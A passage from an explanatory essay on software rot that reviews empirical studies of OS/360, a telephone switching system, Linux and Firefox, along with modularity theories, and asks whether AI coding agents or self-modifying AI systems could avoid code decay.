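# Software rot in large systems, and whether advanced AI could escape it

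## What software rot is, and what escaping it would mean

Software rot is the growing difficulty of making useful changes to a software system, caused by earlier changes to it. Large programs that stay in use for decades need constant alteration, and many owners end up replacing them. Developers who maintain old systems report that the code gets worse, even though a program is a sequence of stored symbols, which do not wear out as a bearing does. On the same machine, with the same inputs, a program will do in twenty years what it does today.

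Eick, Graves and colleagues (1999), in *Does Code Decay?*, found this opinion to be almost unanimous among the developers of a telephone switching system. The system was fifteen years old and had about 100 million lines of source code, and more than 10,000 developers had worked on it. The paper defines code as decayed if it is harder to change than it should be, a definition that works equally well for software rot. A change can require more of the developers' working time, take longer to complete, or leave the software at a lower quality. Schedules and quality standards for the switching system were fixed, so decay there would appear mainly as extra effort. The system's records supported the developers' opinion on the whole, though Eick and colleagues call the evidence mixed.

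### A small program that gains features

Suppose a bicycle-hire shop has a program with three parts, which record hires, work out late fees and text customers. Each part is a module, a piece of a program that a programmer should be able to understand and change largely on its own. The functions that a module offers to the rest of the program make up its interface. The fees module calls one of the hires module's functions to find out when a bicycle is due back. This makes the hires module a dependency of the fees module, so a change to what the hires module supplies may require a change to the fees module too. The program also has tests, short pieces of code that run it on a known case and check the answer. One test checks that a customer who returns a bicycle three hours late, at £2 an hour, is charged £6.

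Now the shop lets customers extend a hire, and wants its messages to give the latest time to which a hire can be extended. The programmer changes the due-back function to return this later time. The messages are now correct, but the fees module uses the same function, so a bicycle three hours late incurs no fee and the £6 test fails. This is a regression, behaviour that worked before a change and fails after it. If the programmer doesn't fix the fault, whoever takes the next task starts with an inherited test failure, which is a test of earlier work that already fails in the code they receive.

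Say the programmer fixes it. The shop then stops charging late fees to guests of a nearby hotel, whose booking numbers all begin with H. Because the complaints had been about the text messages, the programmer makes the messages module leave out the fee for any booking that begins with H. A year later, a second programmer builds a web page that shows customers what they owe, finds that it shows fees to hotel guests, and copies the check into the page. Then the shop extends the exemption to members of a cycling club, whose booking numbers have no special letter. Each earlier change did what the shop wanted at the time, but changing this one rule now takes edits in two places, and nobody can rule out a third without reading the whole program.

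A programmer could fix this by moving the rule about who pays into the fees module. This is called refactoring, which means reorganising code to make it easier to change without altering what it does. The tests help check that behaviour hasn't changed, because they should pass both before and after. The shop could also pay for a rewrite, which replaces the program, or a large part of it, with new code. It would then have to rediscover the hotel rule unless someone had written it down.

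Some changes would disturb the program more than others. In *Why Does Software Rot?*, the economist Robin Hanson distinguishes a system's content, which people can change without changing the rest, from its architecture, which they can't change that way. In the hire program, the hourly rate is content. The assumption that each hire has exactly one due-back time is architecture, because all the modules rely on it. Hanson uses this distinction to argue that artificial minds would rot too.

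### How changes do the damage

In his 1994 talk *Software Aging*, David Parnas imagined a colleague objecting that software is mathematics and that a correct theorem stays correct. He agreed but thought this hardly relevant. He argued that a designer usually starts from a simple concept, and that programmers who know it can tell where in a large program a change belongs. Programmers who do not know it make changes that contradict it, and anyone who wants to understand the program must then learn the exceptions as well as the original rules. After enough of these changes, which Parnas called "ignorant surgery", neither the original designers nor the people who made the changes understand the program. Hurried maintainers make this worse by letting the documentation fall out of date and by adding new code beside the old, which is easier than modifying code they do not understand but makes the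 program grow.

Eick and colleagues attach several cautions to their definition. Code can be correct and still be decayed, as when the hire program charges every customer properly but is needlessly hard to change. Decaying software may also be gaining value, since the changes that tangle it also bring the extensions and the web page. Costs can rise without decay, because the later requests may simply be harder. The phrase "than it should be" is also hard to pin down, because some code has a difficult job and developers differ in ability, for which Eick and colleagues had no definitive correction. A rise in the cost of changes is therefore weak evidence of rot on its own. Better evidence would come from making the same change to two versions of a program with different histories, but ordinary company records seldom contain such a comparison.

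### Problems that resemble rot

Environment drift occurs when unchanged software fails because the hardware, the libraries (shared code that many programs use) or the needs around it have changed. Parnas gave the example of a program he wrote in 1960, which would still do its job perfectly if he could find a Bendix computer to run it on, but which nobody would want to use. The terminology is inconsistent. Programmers often call drift "bit rot", and Hinsen (2017), in *Sustainable software and reproducible research*, notes that "software rot" commonly means this too. He prefers "software collapse" because the software stays as it was while its foundations move, as in an earthquake. Lemire (2015), in *Would an artificial intelligence “grow old”?*, distinguishes bit rot, which comes from a lack of updating, from the decay that concerns Hanson, which comes from updating. The two are connected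 in practice, since drift forces owners to make changes and changes can cause rot.

Other programs fail because they have run for too long without a restart. In the 1991 Gulf War, a Patriot missile battery at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, failed to track and intercept an incoming Scud missile. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), an inquiry by the auditors of the US Congress, traced the failure to a tracking calculation that became less accurate the longer the system ran. According to the report, the battery had been running for over 100 hours, but its designers had expected it to operate for only a few hours in one place. An Army memo quoted in the Seattle Times (1991) said a reboot would have made the error less likely. Parnas distinguishes a similar fault, the slowing of programs that fail to release memory, from ageing and considers it easier to cure. A restart would not fix the hire program's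 scattered rule about hotel guests.

Technical debt is closer to rot. It is the future work programmers create when they meet a present need in a way that makes later changes harder. Cunningham (1992) introduced the metaphor in *The WyCash Portfolio Management System*, an account of building financial software. He wrote that shipping a rough first version of code is like borrowing money. It speeds development if the team soon repays the loan with a rewrite, but until then all time spent on "not-quite-right code" counts as interest. Researchers later worked on a common definition, including at a 2016 seminar at Dagstuhl, a German computer science centre. *A Practical Guide to Establishing Technical Debt Management* (2026) gives the definition one group agreed on, which covers design and coding choices that are expedient in the short term but can make future changes more costly or impossible.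 The guide adds that this debt matters only if someone plans to change the system.

The check for the letter H was technical debt, and it contributed to rot. But a program can have technical debt in its first version, before anyone has changed it, and it can rot even if nobody took a shortcut. Eick and colleagues give the example of telephone switching software, much of which assumed that a subscriber's phone stays in one place. That assumption was sensible until mobile phones arrived. *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt* (2026) points out that a codebase with little technical debt can still be in serious trouble if the team does not understand it, which is close to what Parnas feared.

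The costs are probably large, though the estimates are rough. Dagstuhl's *Reframing Technical Debt* (2024), the summary of a later workshop, cites a survey in which developers said technical debt took 13.5 hours a week, a third of their working time.

### What could rot in an AI system

A language model is a program that generates text, including computer code. A coding agent is a language model that uses tools to work on a codebase over many steps. It searches the files, makes a change, runs the tests and uses the results to decide what to do next. The model is a neural network, a very large calculation built from simple arithmetic operations. Its results depend on numbers called weights, of which a modern language model has billions. Training adjusts the weights little by little, without anyone writing them by hand, until the network's outputs come closer to what its developers want. The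 weights therefore hold whatever the network has learned, and further training changes them.

The question of whether advanced AI could escape software rot applies to several objects. The most familiar is the code that an AI system maintains for others. *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) observes that each change an agent makes becomes the starting point of its next task. It distinguishes two ways an agent's earlier changes could then make its work harder. The code might pass every test but be awkward to build on, for example because it touches too many files or adds needless dependencies. Or the changes might leave test failures for the next task to inherit. Better-organised code would fix the first problem, while the second requires agents that keep old tests passing.

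An AI system also has software of its own that can rot. The model is surrounded by standing instructions, stored memories, connections to tools and rules about the order of steps, which people or the system itself may revise for years. *Modeling Agentic Technical Debt and Stochastic Tax* (2026) lists conflicting instructions, stale memory and tools without version numbers among the places where technical debt builds up. The problem is most pressing for a self-modifying AI system, one that changes its own code, memory or weights, or directs such changes, because it would have to use parts that may have decayed to repair those same parts.

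The learned weights are the remaining candidate for rot. They have no modules or interfaces designed by a programmer, so Eick and colleagues' definition does not apply directly. The nearest equivalent is loss of plasticity, a trained network's reduced ability to learn new things. For now this is only an analogy, and experiments would have to show how far it holds.

### Prevention, repair and replacement

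An AI system could escape rot by preventing it. Parnas advised programmers to estimate which kinds of change are likely and to confine everything that each change would affect to one module. In the hire program, the rule for who pays late fees would have been in one module from the start. He also wanted precise documentation, and a review of every design by someone responsible for the product's long-term future. He did not think this would be enough, because designers can predict only roughly what users will want, and over the years owners will ask for things that break the original assumptions. Many of the other obstacles he lists are human ones: programmers are impatient to see a first version run, managers care about the next deadline, and some authors resent review. An AI system might well be free of these, but poor foresight would still limit it unless it could predict what its users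 will want much better than people can.

Repair means undoing decay with little effort after it has happened. Parnas recommended restoring structure with every change, rewriting the documentation, cutting out the worst sections and merging versions of a product that had diverged. He once asked an undergraduate to document a program that had stopped working after its author had left the country. The student had to examine every routine closely and suggested some changes as a result, after which the program worked again. Parnas expected repair of a large family of products to take perhaps several years, while new demands kept arriving.

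Replacement means starting over with little money or effort. Parnas wanted owners to plan for it, as sensible car buyers do, and to set aside money and people. Cunningham's team replaced its code piece by piece, revising or rewriting mature sections many times, but it had only about four megabytes of source code, and everyone on the team knew all of it at least in outline. For a neural network, replacement would mean training a new one from scratch.

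People can already repair and replace software, so an AI system would escape rot by these means only if it made them much cheaper and kept them cheap as systems grew. The evidence differs for each thing that may rot. For code that AI maintains, there are long records of human projects to compare with, and controlled experiments such as one by Pan and colleagues, which uses sequences of only three changes. Evidence about weights comes from training networks on one task after another, and evidence about an AI system's own program comes from much newer work on agents that modify themselves. A good result for one of these does not carry over to the others, because a network that keeps learning well can still write tangled code.

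## What the records of large systems show

Most evidence about software rot comes from records that companies and open-source projects kept for their own purposes, such as release dates, program sizes and logs of who edited which file. Few include how much effort a change took. Researchers therefore count something else, such as the number of files a programmer edited to make a change, and argue that it should rise as the code becomes harder to change.

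### IBM's OS/360

Belady and Lehman (1976), in *A model of large program development*, took this approach with OS/360, the operating system for IBM's System/360 mainframe computers. Over about twelve years IBM had issued more than twenty releases, which corrected faults, supported new hardware and added functions. For each release, Belady and Lehman had the date, the size of the system, the number of modules added, deleted or changed, and some information about staff time, machine time and cost. They used 21 sets of observations, leaving out the first release, because no outside users had yet reported faults in it, and another that turned out to be a side branch.

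Individual releases varied a great deal, but the averages changed smoothly. The system gained about 200 modules per release throughout the period, and programmers had to handle a growing share of all its modules to get each release out. The curve that Belady and Lehman fitted puts this share at 0.14 + 0.0012R² for release number R, which is about 14% at the start and 62% by the twentieth release. Programmers handled around eleven modules a day throughout, even though IBM changed its methods, tools and staffing levels over those years.

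At the fifth release, the fitted lines give a system of 1,760 modules, of which programmers handled about 300. At eleven modules a day, that is 27 days of work. At the twentieth release, they handled about 2,950 of 4,760 modules, which is nearly nine months of work, and the system still gained only 200 modules. These figures show only the general trend, because real releases overlapped in time and were scattered widely around the lines. But the intervals between releases did lengthen, and Belady and Lehman's plot of the system's growth against days instead of release numbers showed it slowing.

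There also seemed to be a limit to how much the system could grow in one release. Nearly all releases added fewer than about 400 modules, and the three that added more had problems. IBM had to follow one of them with an unplanned clean-up release. The other two were late and performed disappointingly, and at release 20 the operating system split into at least two independent systems, which was also unplanned. The limit did not change for almost a decade, while IBM adopted high-level languages and better tools and its staff gained experience. Belady and Lehman concluded that it was probably a property of the whole organisation that maintained the system. If so, we can infer little from the figure of 400 about a system maintained by AI agents, whose organisation would be quite different.

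Belady and Lehman stated three laws. A system in use keeps changing until its owners judge that freezing it and building another would be cheaper. Its "entropy", or lack of structure, increases unless someone works specifically to prevent it. Its growth follows steady long-run trends, though it can be erratic from one release to the next. These patterns come from only 21 data points, so "law" is a strong word for them. Lehman (1980) later wrote that immutable laws of nature clearly do not govern the process, because people make all the changes. In another 1980 paper, Lehman compared software with hardware. Manufacturers make major changes to hardware by redesigning it and building a new model, whereas programmers add new capability on top of an existing structure without redesigning the whole.

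OS/360 offers only thin evidence for the second law, the one that concerns rot. Belady and Lehman had no direct measure of structure, so they measured complexity by the share of modules handled in each release, a definition they called "clearly inadequate". That share would rise if the modules had become more entangled, but also if IBM's customers had started asking for more ambitious changes. Programmers handled a larger share in releases where they worked faster, which Belady and Lehman took as a sign that hurried teams remove the symptoms of a fault and leave the cause. Several people who had worked on or observed the process agreed. But the share and the speed were both calculated from the same count of modules handled, so they would tend to rise together anyway.

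Belady and Lehman also built simple mathematical models of what might be happening. One divides a fixed budget into three parts. Managers spend some of it on progress, such as repairing faults, and some on "antiregressive" work, which includes documentation, learning the system and restructuring. The rest goes on the extra work caused by past neglect of antiregressive work. In simulations, managers neglected antiregressive work because it had no immediate benefit. When progress slowed, they became alarmed and put more effort into antiregressive work for a time, then relaxed again. This produced cycles like those in the OS/360 data, with complexity rising over the long run.

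Another model puts a ceiling on size. Suppose a team works h hours a week, repairing an error takes R hours, and writing a new module takes E hours. Each hour of work introduces F errors, and each existing module gives rise to D more errors a week. If the system has m modules and r errors appear each week, then

h = R·r + E·(dm/dt)

r = F·h + D·m

The first equation divides the team's hours between repair and growth. As m increases, repair takes more of those hours, and growth stops when m approaches h(1 − FR)/(DR). Hiring more people raises this ceiling. Cutting the team later can leave the system above its new ceiling, and errors then accumulate. On these assumptions, a maintainer that repaired errors in half the time would more than double the ceiling, but the ceiling would disappear only if repairs took no time or a large system produced no more errors than a small one. The model assumes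 the effect of size rather than testing it, but its prediction that growth should slow can be checked against other systems.

Lehman and his colleagues went on to study other commercial systems and had extended the list to eight laws by 1996. They found that growth was linear or slower. Władysław Turski summed this up in a formula in which the growth at each release equals a constant divided by the square of the system's current size. He reasoned that programmers must consider every possible interaction between parts. A system that followed this formula would grow as the cube root of its release number, so doubling its size would take eight times as many releases. Israeli and Feitelson's *The Linux Kernel as a Case Study in Software Evolution* reports, however, that M. J. Lawrence examined several systems in 1982 and concluded that the work rate was not constant and that the changes in size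 between releases were random.

### One subsystem of a telephone switch

Eick and colleagues had much more detailed records for their telephone switching system, because its developers had logged every edit. They analysed one of its roughly 50 subsystems, which had about 100 modules (directories of files) and 2,500 files. Developers using about 500 login names had made 130,000 edits to this subsystem and grouped them into some 27,000 change requests, each with its dates and a short explanation.

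The main measure was the share of change requests that touched more than one file. A programmer who has to edit several files may need help from colleagues who know the unfamiliar ones, and is more likely to be altering an interface. The share fell while the subsystem was new, as one would expect, since early development involves many files at once. It reached a low of under 2% in 1989 and then climbed to over 5% in 1996, when about 19 requests in 20 still touched a single file. Eick and colleagues checked this trend by averaging the data over windows of different widths. Over medium windows, the fall and the later rise were both statistically significant, but the fluctuations that appeared over narrow windows could have been chance.

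Changes that touch more files may still stay within one module, so Eick and colleagues drew maps to see whether modules were becoming entangled. They placed two modules close together if developers had often changed both under the same request. The map for the end of 1988 had two clear clusters, one of 11 modules and the other of 26. They measured the separation by dividing the distance between the clusters' centres by a measure of the spread within them. This figure fell from 6.43 in 1988 to 3.77 in 1989 and 3.56 in 1996, by which time no clusters were visible on the map. Developers could once work on one cluster without touching the other, and Eick and colleagues suggest that new features nobody had anticipated helped to end this.

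The timing fits poorly with gradual decay. More than nine-tenths of the fall in separation happened in 1989, when the share of requests touching several files was at its lowest. Entanglement might take years to increase the number of files touched. But each map used all the changes up to its date, so the 1988 map depended heavily on the early period, and its clusters may partly reflect how the developers first built the subsystem.

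The researchers then asked whether past changes predict future faults. They counted the faults in each module over two years, going by which modules the fixes touched, and tried to predict the counts from what they knew about the modules beforehand. In their best model, a module's expected number of faults is proportional to

the sum, over all its past changes, of e^(−0.75 × age in years) × log(lines added + lines deleted)

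In the model, large, recent changes count most toward a module's predicted faults. A change loses about half its weight each year. Once the model included the size and date of changes, adding the module's size, standard measures of its complexity, or the number of developers who had worked on it did not improve the predictions. A weaker model used the average age of a module's lines instead. It predicted about two-thirds as many faults in code a year older than otherwise similar code.

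Eick and colleagues plausibly treat this as evidence that changes cause faults, but it is not quite evidence of rot. If each change did lasting damage, a module's old changes would keep adding to its faults, but in this model they soon hardly matter. The pattern better fits programmers making mistakes that they and their users find over the next year or two. The result for older lines can also be explained differently, since lines may survive for years because they were right in the first place or because nobody has needed to change what they do. In some comparisons, the weaker model did only marginally better than assuming that modules with many past faults would have many in future, which requires no theory about changes.

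The fault study also found no link between faults and the loss of modularity shown in the maps. Modules that developers had often changed together with many others did not have more faults than their other changes would predict. Eick and colleagues acknowledge that the loss of modularity may have been harmless, but they think the size of changes probably hid its effect, because changes that touch many files also tend to be large.

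Rot is supposed to make changes take more effort, but the switching system had records of working hours only for whole features, such as call waiting. A feature typically took hundreds of requests, and Eick and colleagues had usable data on just 54 features. In their model, features that touched more files took more hours, and the effect grew faster as the number of files increased, so touching a moderate number might not be serious. But the model explained only 38% of the variation in effort on a logarithmic scale. It also implied that, other things being equal, features with more separate edits took less work. The researchers found this puzzling and traced it to about five features that took a great deal of effort but very few edits. Without the term for the number of edits, the model's explanatory power fell by nearly half. They describe the results as suggestive and warn that the model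 may fit the quirks of its small sample.

A 1983 study by Iris Vessey and Ron Weber, which Eick and colleagues cite, found an even weaker connection in business programs written in Cobol, a language common in banks and government offices. The programs' complexity, their modularity and how often people had modified them together accounted for only 12% of the variation in how often they needed repairs.

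Changes to the subsystem spread across more files over time, and features that touched more files seemed to take more work. But the effort model used by Eick and colleagues does not show whether the same kind of change took more hours late in the system's life than early on. In *Inferring change effort from configuration management databases* (1998), Todd Graves and Audris Mockus, two members of the team, estimated that comparable changes to the switching system became about 20% harder each year. This is more direct evidence of rot than the number of files touched, though they had to infer the effort for each change from totals that covered many changes. Eick and colleagues admit that growth alone could explain some of the rise in files touched and some of the loss of modularity. They also report no sign of "dramatic, widespread decay", which they say is unsurprising in a successful product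 to which developers could still add features after fifteen years.

### Linux

The Linux kernel is the central part of an operating system that Linus Torvalds announced in 1991 and that thousands of people have since worked on. All its releases are public, so anyone can study the code instead of relying on a company's records. In *Evolution in Open Source Software*, Godfrey and Tu examined 96 versions from March 1994 to January 2000. They expected growth to slow as the kernel became larger and more complex, particularly because it can be hard to persuade volunteers to do dull work such as testing and restructuring.

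Growth accelerated instead. The kernel went from 165,000 lines, including comments and blanks, to more than two million. Godfrey and Tu fitted a curve to the versions in which developers tried out new features, leaving out comments and blank lines:

size in lines = 0.21X² + 252X + 90,055

where X is the number of days since version 1.0. The curve fits almost perfectly. It implies that the kernel was gaining about 250 lines a day at the start and almost 1,100 a day by day 2,000. Under Turski's formula, the rate would have fallen steeply.

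Other researchers soon looked for the same pattern in other systems, with mixed results. Godfrey and Tu's *Growth, evolution, and structural change in open source software* (2001) reports that several open-source systems appear not to obey some of Lehman's laws. Robles, Amor and colleagues (2005) repeated the Linux study with newer data and extended it to the BSD family of operating systems. Israeli and Feitelson describe a study of 8,621 open-source projects in which an accelerating curve generally fitted better than a straight line, especially for large projects. They also describe a study that found linear growth in both Linux and FreeBSD, a BSD system, and others in which some projects slowed down, stopped growing or shrank.

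Linux's accelerating growth is strong evidence that size doesn't soon bring development to a halt, but it doesn't show that the code stayed easy to change. More than half of the Linux code consists of device drivers, the programs that let the kernel control hardware such as network cards. Drivers are often large and complicated, but they depend little on each other or on the rest of the kernel. A programmer can write a new one without understanding the others, and old ones stay in the kernel in case somebody still needs them. Much of the remaining code consists of separate versions for different processors. Godfrey and Tu found that any working copy of the kernel is likely to include only 15% to 50% of the source files, and the core that nearly every copy shares is small. Most of the growth was therefore in code where changes were least likely to affect anything else.

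The number of contributors grew as well. A larger team can produce more even if each change becomes somewhat harder, and these studies did not measure hours of work. Godfrey and Tu also mention Perl, an open-source programming language that fared worse. Its maintainers were redesigning the core because they considered the existing version almost unmaintainable.

Israeli and Feitelson extended the record to 810 versions, released between March 1994 and August 2008, and used it to examine all eight laws. Growth was faster than linear until about 2003 and then closer to linear. Israeli and Feitelson conclude that Torvalds was wrong when he predicted in 1999 that growth would slow down. He expected this because users would need fewer new functions from the kernel, not because the code would become too complex.

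| Law, with the date Israeli and Feitelson give | What it claims | What they found in Linux |
|---|---|---|
| Continuing change (1974) | Software must keep adapting or it will satisfy its users less | Code for new processors and devices grew along with the rest |
| Increasing complexity (1974) | Complexity rises unless someone works to reduce it | Total complexity rose, but the average per function fell |
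| Self-regulation (1974) | Feedback keeps growth on a steady trend | Growth was fairly steady, with no direct sign of a regulating mechanism |
| Constant work rate (1980) | An organisation's rate of work stays the same | The release rate was fairly stable from 1997 to 2003, though the number of contributors grew |
| Conservation of familiarity (1980) | The need to stay familiar with a system limits each release | Changes were small within a production series and large between one series and the next |
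| Continuing growth (1980) | Functions must keep increasing to satisfy users | Clear growth in functions and code |
| Declining quality (1996) | Quality will seem to fall unless owners maintain and adapt the system | Use of Linux grew and a measure of maintainability improved |
| Feedback system (1974, restated in 1996) | Development responds to feedback from many people at many levels | Anecdotal support only |

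The laws about growth and continuing change fit the records well, but they would also hold for a system that never rotted. The law of increasing complexity matters more here, and Israeli and Feitelson point out that it is almost impossible to refute. Under this law, complexity rises unless someone works to reduce it, so any fall in complexity can be explained by such work. A fair test would need a record of how much work programmers put into restructuring, but they often tidy code while they extend it, so nobody can separate the two.

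Israeli and Feitelson measured a function's complexity by counting the points at which it can take one path or another and adding one, so a function with a single "if" scores 2. The median score in Linux fell from 4 in 1994 to 2 by 2003, and the proportion of functions scoring above 10, a common warning level, fell from 15% to about 8%. This was partly because developers added many small, simple functions, which lowered both figures without making any old function simpler. The number of functions scoring 50 or more rose from 15 in version 1.0 to about 400 in the 2.6 series.

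Some of these very complex functions did improve. The highest score in the data set, nearly 600, belonged to a function that chose an action for each numerical request code by working through a list of cases that had become very long. Then a developer replaced the list with a lookup table, and the score dropped to 6. Critics of the measure would say that little had changed, since the program still had to handle as many kinds of request and someone still had to test them all. Israeli and Feitelson think the table is easier to understand and maintain, and count the change as a real reduction in complexity.

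A larger problem is that the measure covers what is inside functions but not the links between them. In the bicycle-hire program, the check for the letter H adds one branch to the messages module and one to the web page. Each function is still simple by this measure, and adding a few small functions elsewhere would lower the program's average. The difficulty comes from having the same rule in two places. Israeli and Feitelson wanted to measure one kind of link, the use of shared data by separate parts of a program, but left it out because existing methods miss many cases. Their composite measure of maintainability, which gives higher scores for short functions, few branches and plenty of comments, also omits the links between functions. Eick and colleagues' maps of modules that change together come closer to measuring the tangling Parnas described.

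One result from Linux allows a rough comparison with OS/360. Israeli and Feitelson measured the share of files that programmers added, deleted or modified in each development version from 1994 to 2003. Belady and Lehman had used nearly the same quantity to measure complexity in OS/360, where its rise suggested the second law. In Linux, the share stayed roughly stable, apart from some decline in the first couple of years. The comparison is loose because Linux's development versions came out days apart, while IBM's releases were much larger events. Linux's independent drivers would also hold the share down. This suggests that a system can grow a great deal without each release disturbing more of it, provided that most of the growth goes into parts that hardly depend on each other.

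### What the records cannot separate

The records contain errors, particularly where people describe their own work. Israeli and Feitelson cite a survey in which managers estimated that 17.4% of maintenance was spent correcting faults, while a study of actual changes to source code found a figure about three times higher. Another comparison, of three software products, found that the written change logs omitted up to 80% of the changes in the code. Automatic records of edits avoid this problem but contain little about why a change was hard.

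Growth is the most obvious alternative explanation for what Eick and colleagues found. When a subsystem has more files, a typical change may touch more of them even if the design is no worse than before, because developers may have split one large file into three. Dividing by size only partly solves this problem. If a program's functions must work together, growth may itself cause the damage, and correcting for size would then remove some of the rot from the measurement along with the growth. In Linux, the kind of growth matters as well as the amount.

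The requests may also have become harder. Supporting mobile phones, for example, was hard on a switch designed on the assumption that every phone stays in one place. It would also have been hard on a system with no history of bad changes if the original design had made the same assumption. Graves and Mockus compared changes that looked alike in the records, but such records don't measure a request's difficulty independently of the code.

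Staff turnover could produce the same trends without any change in the code. Programmers who know a system well can often make a change in one place, while newcomers may edit several files to do the same thing. Eick and colleagues list turnover and inexperience among the risks for decay, but they could not correct for differences between developers. The switching system's developers were also reorganised at some point. They had owned modules, so adding a feature took work from the owner of every module involved. One of the organisations then gave developers ownership of features instead, and let them edit whatever modules they needed. Eick and colleagues mention that this complicates their finding about the number of developers and faults. It could well have increased the number of files in a single change request too.

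If much of the extra work of maintaining an aging system comes from people leaving and taking their knowledge with them, an AI system that could reread the whole program for every task, or keep reliable notes about it, might avoid that part of the work without writing better code. If the extra work comes from the structure of the code, the AI system would still have to do it, though perhaps faster. We cannot determine from the records of human maintenance how much each cause contributes.

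Survivorship bias, by contrast, makes rot look milder than it is. Researchers can collect fourteen or fifteen years of history only from a system that lasted that long, and the owners of OS/360, the switching system and Linux all thought their systems worth maintaining. Systems that became impossible to change may have disappeared after a few years, leaving no records that anyone wanted to study. Eick and colleagues had heard anecdotal reports of such systems but could not say whether decay is ever fatal. The same selection happens inside a program, because developers remove or rewrite some of the worst code and what remains looks healthier. Growth, harder requests and turnover can make rot in these records look worse than it is, and none of the studies gives a way to work out which error is larger.

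## Theories of why software becomes harder to change

Staff turnover and tangled modules are two of the possible explanations for rot. *Technical Debt in Large Systems* (Sturtevant, 2013) lists ten reasons why large systems are hard to design and maintain, including change propagation, architectural lock-in and the loss of information about the designers' intent. Several of these can affect a program at once.

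### Dependencies that spread

The best-known explanation concerns how the parts of a system affect each other. In *The Architecture of Complexity*, Simon (1962) described a building whose outer walls insulate perfectly. The walls between its rooms insulate well but not perfectly, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. If the cubicles start at very different temperatures, those in the same room will be about equally warm after several hours, though the rooms may still differ widely. After several days, the whole building will be at almost the same temperature.

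Simon called such systems nearly decomposable. Interactions between their subsystems are weak compared with interactions within each subsystem, but not negligible. Each subsystem behaves almost independently in the short run, while its long-run behavior depends only on the aggregate behavior of the others. One thermometer in each room is therefore enough to track temperature throughout the building over the long run.

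A nearly decomposable program would be easy to maintain, because a programmer could change one module without thinking much about the rest. Simon noted that vanishingly few conceivable systems have this property, though many natural ones do. He explained this with a story about two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, whose watches each have about 1,000 parts. Whenever the telephone interrupts Tempus, his unfinished watch falls to pieces. Hora builds stable sub-assemblies of about ten parts, so he loses only the sub-assembly he is working on. Simon estimated that if there is a 1% chance of an interruption each time a part is added, Tempus will take about 4,000 times as long as Hora to make a watch.

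Stable sub-assemblies help explain how complex systems arise, but they don't keep a program decomposable as people change it. If a program has many groups of modules, most possible links are between groups, so programmers who add links wherever convenient will tend to destroy the separation unless someone protects it. The comparison with heat is also limited, because a slightly warmer room warms its neighbour only slightly, while a single call between modules can pass on a complete failure, as when the bicycle-hire program stopped charging late fees.

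Long before his talk on ageing, Parnas argued in *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules* (1972) that each likely change should be confined to one module. His example was a small program that makes an index. It reads lines of text, produces further versions of each line by repeatedly moving the first word to the end, and prints all the versions in alphabetical order. The usual design has a module for each step (input, shifting, alphabetising and output) and another to run them in sequence. These modules share the tables that hold the text, so they all depend on how the tables are arranged.

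In Parnas's alternative, each module hides a design decision from the others. Only the line-storage module knows how the program stores text, and any other module that needs a character has to call one of its functions. Parnas called this information hiding. He compared the designs by listing five decisions that programmers might well want to change later:

| Decision that may change | Modules to edit if each step is a module | Modules to edit if each module hides a decision |
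|---|---|---|
| The format of the input | One | One |
| Keeping every line in main memory | All | Line storage |
| Packing four characters into each unit of memory | All | Line storage |
| Keeping an index of the shifted lines instead of storing them in full | Shifting, alphabetising and output | Shifting |
| Alphabetising the whole list at once | At least alphabetising and output | Alphabetising |

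Parnas pointed out that the two designs could produce identical running programs. The difference is in the text that programmers read and edit.

Parnas's evidence is an argument about a program that a good programmer could write in a week or two. He thought information hiding made the program easier to understand, but called this a "subjective judgment". Information hiding also depends on designers guessing which decisions will change. Parnas found a mistake of this kind in his own design, which specified the order of the shifted lines and so ruled out a version that produced them in alphabetical order from the start.

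*The Impact of Component Modularity on Design Evolution*, by MacCormack, Rusnak and Baldwin, describes a more ambitious academic claim, that modular designs make it easier to meet demands nobody specified in advance. This is plausible for a new way of storing text, even one Parnas had not imagined, but less so for a demand that affects many modules at once, such as making telephones mobile.

The same three researchers had earlier compared the designs of Linux and the Mozilla web browser in *Exploring the Structure of Complex Software Designs* (2006). They used propagation cost, a measure of how far changes could spread through a program. It is the percentage of ordered pairs of modules in which a change to the first module could force a change in the second, either directly or through a chain of dependencies. Each module is also paired with itself, and those pairs always count toward the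 percentage.

A program with six modules has 36 ordered pairs of modules, counting each module paired with itself. If the modules form two groups of three, with every module depending on the other two in its group and no links between the groups, a change can reach only the three modules in its own group. That makes 9 pairs per group, or 18 of the 36, so the propagation cost is 50%.

Now a programmer makes one module in group B depend on one in group A. A change anywhere in A can then spread through that link to all of B. This adds 9 pairs, for a total of 27, or 75%. If another programmer adds a link in the opposite direction, any change can reach every module, and the propagation cost is 100%, which further links can't raise. The number of direct dependencies has grown only from 12 to 14, but the number of pairs has doubled.

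The parts of a larger program can lose their separation even more abruptly. Twenty separate groups of equal size, each fully linked within itself, have a propagation cost of 5%. Nineteen one-way links that join the groups in a chain raise it to 52.5%, and one more link from the end of the chain back to the start raises it to 100%. The programmer who adds that last link may see nothing unusual about it. Removing a few well-chosen links could likewise reverse much of the increase.

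If dependencies inevitably spread, propagation cost should rise in any system that developers keep changing. The Firefox browser gives mixed evidence. *How maintainable is the Firefox codebase?* (2013) found that propagation cost stayed steady and that the average number of direct dependencies per file fell over time. But 21% of files were highly interconnected, a share that had risen significantly after version 3.0. MacCormack and his co-authors found that a redesign by Mozilla's developers succeeded in making the browser more modular. So dependencies don't have to keep spreading, though such redesigns take programmers' time.

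Propagation cost measures how far a change could spread, which may be much further than it does. In the Firefox study, a change to a randomly chosen file could directly affect 10 files on average and indirectly affect more than 2,300. Most changes probably affect far fewer, because a programmer can often change the inside of a file without changing anything other files rely on. Even late in the telephone switching system's records, nearly all requests touched only one file. The measure also weights harmless and dangerous links equally.

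### Repairs that create new faults

Dependencies matter more if programmers overlook them. Frederick Brooks, who managed the OS/360 project during its design phase, estimated in *The Mythical Man-Month* that fixing a defect has a 20% to 50% chance of introducing another. A defect appears as a failure in one place but often has less obvious effects across the system, so a programmer who makes the smallest possible repair may miss them. The person making the repair also usually did not write the code, and is often a junior programmer or a trainee.

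Suppose each repair creates r new faults on average. Fixing one fault takes one repair, which creates r faults. Repairing those creates r² more, and so on. The expected number of repairs is

1 + r + r² + r³ + … = 1/(1 − r), if r is less than 1

If each repair introduces r new faults on average, removing one original fault and all the faults that follow from it takes an average of 1.25 repairs at r = 0.2, 2 at r = 0.5 and 10 at r = 0.9. At r = 1, each repair on average replaces one fault with another, so the expected number of repairs has no limit.

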